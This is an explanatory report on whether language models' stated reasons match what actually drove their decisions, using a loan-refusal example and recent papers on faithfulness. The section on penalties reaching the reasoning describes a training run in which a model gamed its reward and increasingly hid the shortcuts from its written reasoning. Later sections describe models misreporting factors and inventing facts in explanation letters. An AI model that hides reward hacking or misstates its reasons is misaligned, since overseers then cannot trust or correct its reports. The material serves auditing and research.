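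This method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten sets of questions when used with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 72.3 percent on grade-school math and from 59.9 to 81.6 percent on questions about dates. It fell from 72.5 to 63.0 percent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend more on recalling facts. When the model had to predict the program's output itself, instead of software running it, its math score dropped by 50.8 points.

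For the loan application, the model might write:

```
debt_ratio = 0.41
missed_payments = 2
limit = 0.40
decline = debt_ratio > limit and missed_payments > 0
```

The software runs these lines and returns a refusal. Nothing outside the program can affect that step, so the program is a faithful account of how its own values lead to the decision. Anyone can change the debt ratio to 0.39, run the program again and get an approval.

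But the program doesn't show why the model set the limit at 0.40. If the model writes 0.40 for applicants from postcode 00417 and 0.45 for everyone else, the postcode affects the decision without appearing in the code. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to program remains opaque, and Luo and colleagues point out that hidden factors can influence the model's choice of program.

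A program can also be wrong and still produce the right answer. The model correctly answered a question about whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, based on a reasoning chain that contained the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

Later systems have the same weak point. *Logic-LM* (2023) has a language model translate a problem into formal logic for a solver, and describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct." A wrong formulation can lead to a wrong answer, but the solver still follows it exactly. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) still has to allow for translation errors, by relaxing the logical rules and looking for the point where the chain of reasoning breaks.

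A lender could keep the model from choosing the limit by writing one program for all applicants and having the model fill in only the facts. The program would then be a scoring model, and the language model would no longer make the decision.

### Training on what the model would have done otherwise

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead train the model to write reasoning from which another model can predict its behavior. With planted cues, the procedure is:

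1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence of the cue, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction come out right.
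4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The researchers repeat this for up to six rounds. In one test question, a woman eats a donut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this was morally acceptable. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but agreed with it as if it had judged the question on its merits. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then said it would adjust its response to fit the user's view.

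To score the training, Hase and Potts checked whether a model that read the reasoning could tell which answers a cue had changed. The score is

√(share of changed answers caught × share of unchanged answers cleared),

so a reader that blames the cue every time scores zero. Across four sets of questions, gpt-oss-120b gained 31 to 48 points out of 100. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader caught 87 percent of the changed answers, up from 12 percent, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of the others. The best instruction the researchers tried on another large model left it 25 points below the trained version.

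Suppose a loan model reached those rates for the postcode, and the postcode was decisive in 100 of 1,000 refusals. Its reasoning would mention the postcode's role in 87 of those 100 and omit it in 13. At a false alarm rate of 3 percent, it would also wrongly cite the postcode in 27 of the other 900. The reasoning would therefore be wrong in nearly a quarter of the 114 refusals where it cited the postcode as decisive.

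The training usually lowers accuracy by only one or two points, but the lender needs to be able to train the model. The larger limitation is that the training helps mainly with the kind of influence it covers. It did carry over to new cues that recommended an answer. A large Qwen model's score rose from 34 to 72 with cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53 to 57 with cues that warned against one. A lender's model might therefore still not report the influence of an underwriter's "do not approve" note.

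Predictions also improved much less, by about 2 points, on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about a different object or replacing "most" with "least." On two of the four sets, they improved because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning revealed more. Training on planted cues didn't help with these variations. A lender that trained its model to report the use of postcodes would have no assurance that the model also reported factors the lender hadn't thought to include.

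The training also isn't designed to stop a model from using the cue. A loan model could keep declining people for being from 00417 and include that reason in its chain of thought. The disclosure would help an auditor, but the lender would still have to stop the discrimination.

### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

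The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking in the first run.

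The 61 percent refers to the drop in how often hacking-related words appeared, and the number of openly mentioned shortcuts probably fell much less. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently, and the total rose by 26 percent, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Openly mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to 801, while silent ones quadrupled. Judging the run by the model's vocabulary would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement.

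A lender could repeat this mistake by penalizing every chain of thought that mentions a postcode. The penalty would encourage the model to omit the postcode, whether or not it had affected the decision. Hase and Potts also optimize the chain of thought, but they compare it with what the model does when the cue is absent. If the chain of thought omits a cue that changed the answer, it leads to a wrong prediction of the model's answer without that cue.

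### Removing what the explanation leaves out

The gap between an explanation and a decision can be closed from either side. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish training that changes a model's self-descriptions to fit its behavior from training that changes its behavior to fit the descriptions. Luo and colleagues change the behavior, but without training. Their method would treat the loan application as follows:

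1. The model declines the applicant and cites income, debts and missed payments.
2. A second model lists the facts in the application and finds that the explanation doesn't credit the postcode.
3. The second model deletes the postcode from the application.
4. The first model decides again in a new conversation, where it sees only the remaining facts. The lender uses this decision and its explanation.

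The method doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models, but it takes several extra model calls per decision.

In the first experiment, users hinted at an answer to multiple-choice questions. Luo and colleagues mostly used questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation between a fact's influence and how often it appeared as a reason in the explanation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for a Qwen model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for a Gemma model. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for Gemma.

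This was an easy case, because deleting an unmentioned hint leaves a complete, ordinary question. On the stereotype questions, the gains were smaller and less certain. For the larger Qwen model, the number of influential facts missing from the explanations fell from 12 to 6. A smaller Qwen model's explanations cited different facts as reasons each time it answered the same question, so the method deleted different facts each time and created about as many hidden influences as it removed.

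A consistent model could also have a related problem. Suppose the file also shows ten years of on-time payments. If the first explanation doesn't mention them, the method deletes them, and the second decision is harsher because it lacks evidence in the applicant's favor. The postcode could cause this omission if the model writes only about the applicant's faults when it sees 00417, but might also mention the good record for another postcode. The postcode would then affect the final decision by determining which facts remain, even though the model no longer sees the postcode when it makes that decision.

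The method doesn't address factors that an explanation cites but the model didn't use. Luo and colleagues also note that it treats facts as independent, although removing one can change what the others mean. If a fact should never count, a lender can more simply leave it out of the first request. Either way, the model may infer the neighborhood from something else in the file, such as the name of a local employer.

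### Letting a scoring model decide

A lender can instead use a conventional model to make the decision and a language model to turn the first model's SHAP values (estimates of how much each fact contributed) into a letter. The letter can still be wrong, as in the case Pratama and Tseng audited, but the lender can compare it with the SHAP values.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this on the German credit data and on records about employees, school students and law school applicants. For each set they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, without using protected attributes such as sex, age or race. They then took 100 people whom it had turned down and had five language models explain each decision from the three facts with the largest SHAP values. The prompt also gave the person's full profile and the averages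 for people who were accepted. These are the results for German credit, in percent:

| Language model | Stated value correct | Direction of effect correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

Across all four sets of records, 86 percent of the errors about direction presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the credit data, having no checking account and having a credit history labeled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favor, but GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly. An applicant who believed such a letter might open a checking account and become less likely to get the loan.

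Some models also invented facts. When none of the main factors seemed to support the decision, two of the Mistral models told students with no failed classes that they had struggled in the past. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's details with those most common among accepted employees, then based its explanation on the false details. For example, it told people who had received job offers from other companies that they had received few.

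#### Differences between groups

GPT-4o mini made these errors more often for women than for men. It tended to name the checking account as the most important factor in a credit refusal, whatever the SHAP values were. By those values, the checking account was the most important factor for 57 percent of the men but only 38 percent of the women, so the model named the right factor for 90 percent of men and 65 percent of women. Hiding the applicant's sex wouldn't solve this, because the error comes from the other facts in the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

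A more accurate model can still treat groups differently in what it writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote letters for law school applicants, 38 percent of those for non-white applicants stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 percent of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabeled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the 38 percent figure fell to 10 percent. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with the disclaimer covered fewer of the other facts. Withholding race removed nearly all of these disclaimers.

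The tone of some letters also changed with the label. GPT-4o mini used more negative words about older credit applicants when the prompt gave their age as 25.

#### What this arrangement leaves to the lender

Software can catch many of these errors before a letter goes out. Van den Bulck and colleagues had another language model extract the values, directions and ranks from each letter so that they could compare them with the originals. In a manual check of 100 letters, it extracted everything correctly from 94. A lender could also use fixed phrases, such as "number of missed payments in the past year," instead of a language model. US rules on adverse action notices don't require more detail about how a factor counted, and a fixed phrase can't misreport the direction of its effect.

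A letter that matches the SHAP values still doesn't tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. The scoring model also needs numbers or categories as input. If a language model extracts these from a year of bank statements and reports "two missed payments," the lender has to check the result, just as it would have to check a program that a model wrote.

### Checking the reasons for one refusal

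A lender that keeps the language model in charge can still test its explanations one refusal at a time. The following check needs no access to the inside of the model. The lender runs the original application 100 times and takes the majority outcome as the decision. It then changes one fact at a time to a value typical of approved applicants, and runs each version 100 times too. The results might be:

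| Fact | Original | Changed to | Refusals in 100 runs | Decision flips | Stated as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | | | 90 | | |
| Income | $48,000 | $60,000 | 86 | No | Yes |
| Debt ratio | 41% | 30% | 78 | No | Yes |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode | 00417 | 00431 | 40 | Yes | No |

Let *F* be the set of facts that flip the decision and *S* the set of facts that the paragraph states as reasons. Then

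omitted share = |*F* \ *S*| / |*F*|

idle share = |*S* \ *F*| / |*S*|,

where *F* \ *S* means the facts in *F* that are not in *S*, and the bars count them. Two facts flip the decision, the missed payments and the postcode, and the paragraph leaves out the postcode. The omitted share is 1/2. The paragraph gives three reasons, of which income and the debt ratio don't flip anything, so the idle share is 2/3. By this measure, the explanation is neither complete nor sound.

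The idle share may be too high. Changing the debt ratio lowered refusals from 90 to 78, which is probably more than chance, so debt seems to have had some effect. The drop from 90 to 86 after changing income could easily be chance. If the lender counted every fact that clearly changed the refusal rate as used, only income would be idle.

Facts can also matter only in combination. Suppose the lender changes the income and the debt ratio together, and refusals fall to 44. Neither fact flips the decision alone, but the pair does, so both reasons in the paragraph had some basis after all. The result therefore depends on what the lender counts as an influence:

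| A fact counts if changing it | Omitted share | Idle share |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the decision alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Clearly changes the refusal rate | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Flips the decision alone or as part of a pair | 1/4 | 0 |

The paragraph omits the postcode under every definition, so that finding is more reliable than any of the shares. For the last row, the lender should test only pairs in which neither fact flips the decision alone, because a pair that includes the missed payments would probably flip it anyway. With four facts, that leaves one pair. A file with 21 facts could have up to 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. At 100 runs each, a lender would have to choose which ones to test.

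The result also depends on the replacement values. Lowering the debt ratio to 39 percent instead of 30 might have had no effect, and testing one other postcode doesn't show what would happen with the rest. Some inputs also depend on each other. An applicant who earned $60,000 and had the same debts would have a debt ratio of about 33 percent, so keeping the ratio at 41 percent would describe someone with larger debts.

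Even a thorough version of the check covers only the facts that someone lists. If the file included both the applicant's postcode and an employer in the same neighborhood, the model could infer where the applicant lived from either one. Changing the postcode alone might leave the refusal in place, and the check would wrongly indicate that the neighborhood had no influence.
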